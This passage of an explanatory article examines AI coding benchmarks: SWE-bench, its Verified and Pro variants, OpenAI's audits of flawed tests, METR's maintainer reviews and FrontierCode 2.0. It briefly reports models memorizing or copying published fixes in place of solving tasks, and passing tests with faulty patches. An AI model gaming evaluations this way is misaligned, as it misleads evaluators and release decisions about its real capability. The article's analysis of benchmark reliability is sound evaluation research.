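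The low correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the comparison covers at most ten models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Programmers' choices also don't measure correctness, since someone choosing at a glance may prefer a neat completion with a bug.

Training results give another reason to doubt that one skill determines every score. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 19.8% of ExecRepoBench. After Yang and colleagues trained it on about three million examples, including some where it filled a gap in a file using code from the rest of the project, it passed 44.2%, well ahead of models up to ten times its size. Part of this gain may come from learning the format, as with Codex-S on HumanEval. But programmers using the model in an editor need it to handle that format too, and a test of isolated functions wouldn't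 show whether it can.

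## 2023 to 2026: repair tests taken from real software projects

Fixing a bug in a real project usually starts with a complaint from a user, who rarely knows which file is at fault. FixEval gives the model the faulty program without a complaint. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides the complaint and the whole project, and the model must write a change that passes the project's own tests.

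### From a GitHub issue to a task

On GitHub, users report bugs and request features by opening an "issue". A developer can respond with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues turned such pairs of issues and changes into tasks:

1. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn.
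2. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. This left 11,407.
3. They split each pull request in two. The changes to test files became the benchmark's tests, and the other changes became the reference solution.
4. They restored the project to its state before the pull request, added the tests, and ran them once without the reference solution and once with it. They dropped the task if the project failed to install or if no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

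Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it show whether the problem has gone away, while tests that pass both before and after show whether the rest of the software still works. For example, a banking application might contain a version of `below_zero` with `<=` instead of `<`, and a customer might complain that an account emptied to exactly zero counts as overdrawn.

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
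|---|---|---|
| 5, -5 should give False | Fails | Passes |
| 1, 2, -4, 5 should give True | Passes | Passes |

A patch that always returns False would satisfy the customer's complaint and pass the test in the first row, but fail the other test. SWE-bench counts a task as resolved only if every test of both types passes. About 60% of tasks have a single test that checks the fix itself, while the median task has 51 tests that check existing behaviour.

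The model is never given these tests. It receives the text of the issue, without comments written after the developer started on the fix, since those might reveal the solution. It outputs a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

### How the task differs from FixEval's

| | FixEval | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | One contest program of a few hundred tokens | A project with 438,000 lines in 3,010 files, on average |
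| Description | None | The issue, 195 words on average |
| Other help | The judge's verdict, in one version | None |
| Reference solution | An accepted program by the same contestant | The merged fix, which changes 33 lines in 1.7 files on average |
| Tests | AtCoder's, about 25 per problem | The project's, about 121 per task on average |

SWE-bench gives the model an issue that describes what the software should do, which is the most obvious thing missing from FixEval. It also adds the task of finding the faulty code, which makes a failure harder to trace to one cause.

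The many tasks come from a fairly small range of software. Django and the algebra system SymPy together supply 54% of them, and all the tasks are in Python.

In 2023 most projects were too long for a model to read, so Jimenez and colleagues used the BM25 search formula to choose files that resembled the issue. With these files, Claude 2, the best model, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It resolved 4.8% when given exactly the files that the developers had changed, and 5.9% when the researchers cut those files down to the lines around the changes. Finding the right code was therefore an obstacle, but the model still failed on most tasks when it was given that code.

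One failure concerns Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. A user had complained that Sphinx formatted one section wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model that the researchers had trained for such tasks edited the right function, but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The edit failed one of the project's tests, which uses the function with the setting off.

### Newer bugs for Java

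Repair researchers also continue to test current models on Defects4J, the older collection of bugs from Java projects. *RepairBench* (Silva and Monperrus, 2024) publicly ranks leading models by compiling each patch and running tests on it. It uses bugs from Defects4J and a newer collection, *GitBug-Java* (Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus, 2024). Most Defects4J bugs were by then 10 to 15 years old and had probably leaked into training data, so Silva and colleagues searched 51,276 code changes from 2023 and kept 199 bugs from 55 projects. They stored each bug with all the software it needs, so that it will still run if outside packages disappear. However, 81 of the bugs come from one project, and changes from 2023 are no longer more recent than current models' training data. RECENT-JAVA, a set of later bugs in *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026), has the same problem with dates, because its cut-offs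 suit GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, whose training data ends in 2021 and 2023 respectively. *BoostAPR* (2026) uses SWE-bench and version 2.0 of Defects4J, which has 835 bugs. It points out that the Defects4J bugs come with failing tests but no written description, so a model has to infer the problem from the tests.

### SWE-bench Verified and its flaws

SWE-bench relies on issue reports and tests that developers wrote for each other. OpenAI found that some tests rejected correct fixes, some could fail because of the computer's set-up, and many issue reports were too vague. It had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

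SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure of AI coding ability. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, studied 133 entries on the benchmark's public ranking and found that most came from companies. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the leading score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures.

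OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. This table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details of the developers' own solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
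| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task with narrow tests, a user of the code checker Pylint wants its diagram tool to read type hints, so that `a: str = None` appears as a string. The developers' fix adds a helper function called `get_annotation`. The name doesn't appear in the issue, but the test file imports it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named helper still fails the task, because the test file can't load. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks whose tests use names that the fix introduced, and three engineers had reviewed this one for Verified, but it passed both checks.

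Wide tests often come from pull requests that combined several changes. For example, a SymPy developer fixed three issues with the same function in one pull request. The benchmark's description covers only one of those issues, but its tests cover all three.

The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it covered, or 59.4%. OpenAI had chosen those tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, but the other 362 were not audited. Their tests evidently accept at least some solutions, since o3 solved these tasks consistently, but they could still accept wrong ones.

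Models passed some of the 82 tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the leading score had gained in the previous six months. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading score of 80.9% would leave almost no room to measure improvement.

Memorization explains at least part of this. In one of those tasks, the tests require a Django parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, and all three reproduced some fixes or descriptions word for word. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized, so the total effect on scores is unknown.

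Leaked answers and narrow tests are worse together than separately. The models that fail narrow tests are mostly those that work from the description, while a model that remembers the fix also remembers the name the test requires, so the flawed tasks favor memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

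Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro in the same way, but from longer and harder tasks. The benchmark's public set contains 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety. The best score on this set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI published another audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It proceeded differently this time:

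1. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code. (The agents used Codex, which is now the name of OpenAI's coding agent as well as of its models from 2021.) A researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, to be broken.
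3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks, or 34.1%, to be broken.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Unlike the 59.4%, it is a share of the whole public set.

Two of the four common flaws were overly strict tests, which OpenAI had called narrow tests in February, and descriptions that omit something the tests require, which it had called wide tests. The third was misleading descriptions that pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth, low-coverage tests, raises scores instead, because incomplete fixes can pass. The engineers considered low coverage the main problem in 9.4% of the public set, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

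These figures are hard to reconcile with the leading score of 80.3%. If the engineers were right, almost 25% of the tasks (34.1% minus 9.4%) have flaws that should cause correct solutions to fail, and a legitimate score could hardly exceed 75%. If so, the leading model must have passed at least 5% of the tasks, or about 36, despite such flaws. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed the hidden requirements.

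The engineers may also have been too strict. The agents had access to the project's code, and OpenAI explains that nearby code and a project's conventions often settle what a description leaves open. An engineer who judges mainly from the description and the tests could easily call such a task broken. But nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than either figure.

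*SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the entire set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. Some tests required exact class names. This range is close to the engineers' figure excluding low-coverage tests.

Some models had also copied published fixes from the projects' histories instead of solving the tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for this reason.

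OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. It blames the source of the tasks more than the people who assembled them. An issue is often the start of a long conversation between users and maintainers, and developers write tests to check one particular change, without considering other ways to solve the problem. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models.

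OpenAI uses scores from benchmarks like these in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides its decisions on whether a model is safe to release. Errors in the benchmarks can therefore affect those decisions by making a model look less or more capable than it is.

### An audit trail for every score

In both cases, OpenAI did not publish which tasks it had judged to be broken. Ganhotra cites this as a reason for a general rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the leakage checks, the second score on cleaner tasks, and a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and how much uncertainty remains.

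Labels for individual tasks would be the most useful part. With them, anyone could recalculate old scores without the flawed tasks, and the order of two models might change. Suppose that Model A solves 400 of the 500 tasks in Verified, ten of them flawed, and Model B solves 395, none of them flawed (these are made-up numbers):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 tasks | 80.0% | 79.0% |
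| Without the 82 flawed tasks | 93.3% | 94.5% |

Ganhotra wants the same rule for the private benchmarks that companies quote in their announcements. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It did not explain what the benchmark contains or how anyone had checked it, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its tests have the same flaws as those in Verified.

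The proposal has a drawback for benchmarks still in use. A public list of the hidden names and behaviours that the tests require would soon end up in training data, and models would then pass flawed tasks because they had seen the list. A developer could avoid this by publishing only a label for each task, or by repairing the task before describing the flaw. An outside reviewer could check private benchmarks without publishing the tasks.

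Companies already disclose some evidence of memorization. Ganhotra quotes a note about it on SWE-Bench Pro in the GPT-5.5 announcement, and a similar note from Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.7. Readers can tell from such notes that a score may be too high, but can't use them to correct it.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

The audits mostly checked whether tests reject good patches. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the reverse problem, patches that pass the tests but are not good enough. In its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks from Verified. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person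 or a model had written it.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automated ones on average, down from 35 points without it. The published figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the model-written patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

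The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, so the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error estimates leave out. If the true rate were up to two standard errors lower or higher, the gap would be between about 17 and 30 points, so the gap is real but its size is fairly uncertain.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- Core functionality: the patch doesn't properly solve the problem, or contains bugs.
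- Breaks other code: the patch damages another part of the project.
- Code quality: the patch works but is, for instance, too long or ignores the project's conventions.

Only rejections for the first two reasons mean that the tests had accepted a faulty patch. Such patches are like the wrong programs that pass HumanEval's tests, and they occurred even though Verified's tasks have far more tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more patches that passed both the tests and the review than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, a difference the tests could not measure.

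METR also checked whether the tests had rejected good patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This result may still be consistent with OpenAI's audit, which found dozens of tasks with tests that reject correct solutions, because one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. METR's standard was also stricter, since a patch that OpenAI's engineers would count as correct might not be ready to merge if its style was poor.

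The models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a pull request after a review. METR says that better instructions might fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the acceptance rates are probably too low for current models.

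METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores. When the analysis included only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so there is little reason to believe the gap was widening.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Repeating maintainers' reviews for every new model is slow and expensive, so FrontierCode uses standards that maintainers write in advance. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, describes the latest version. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

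Every task has a list of weighted criteria for correctness and design. Some are blocking criteria, and a patch that fails any one of these scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description of the previous version, explains that each model's score on a task is the average over five attempts. Suppose three patches meet all the blocking criteria and earn 70%, 70% and 90% of the available weight, while two others each fail a blocking criterion. The score is then

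```
(0.70 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.46
```

A score of 46% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 46% of the patches. In this example, three of the five met all the blocking criteria, but none met every criterion.

The new version has 43% more blocking criteria and larger tasks. It also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model should find and fix both. These are some of the published scores, with each model at its best setting:

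| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Scores are much further apart on version 2.0 than on version 1.1. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about ten points to almost 28.

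Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and has its own model, SWE-2, in the ranking, so it has an interest in both the results and the choice of criteria. The results don't appear to favour it, since SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models in the announcement. But Cognition bases its idea of good work partly on its experience with Devin, and a company with a different product might have weighted the criteria differently.

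The tasks should be less vulnerable to memorized answers than those in SWE-bench, because the developers revised most of the original solutions. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. While checking the tasks, one of Cognition's agents found a security hole in a project's code, and the company reported it to the maintainers.

FrontierCode's emphasis on thoroughness penalizes models for missing requirements that nobody stated, a problem that also came up in the OpenAI audits. Cognition argues that a competent programmer could infer these requirements from the instructions and the existing code. A programmer could infer that a second copy of the same bug needs fixing but couldn't guess a name like `get_annotation`, and many requirements are harder to classify than these. OpenAI's agents and engineers disagreed about dozens of such cases in SWE-Bench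 Pro, and independent reviewers would probably disagree about some of FrontierCode's criteria too.
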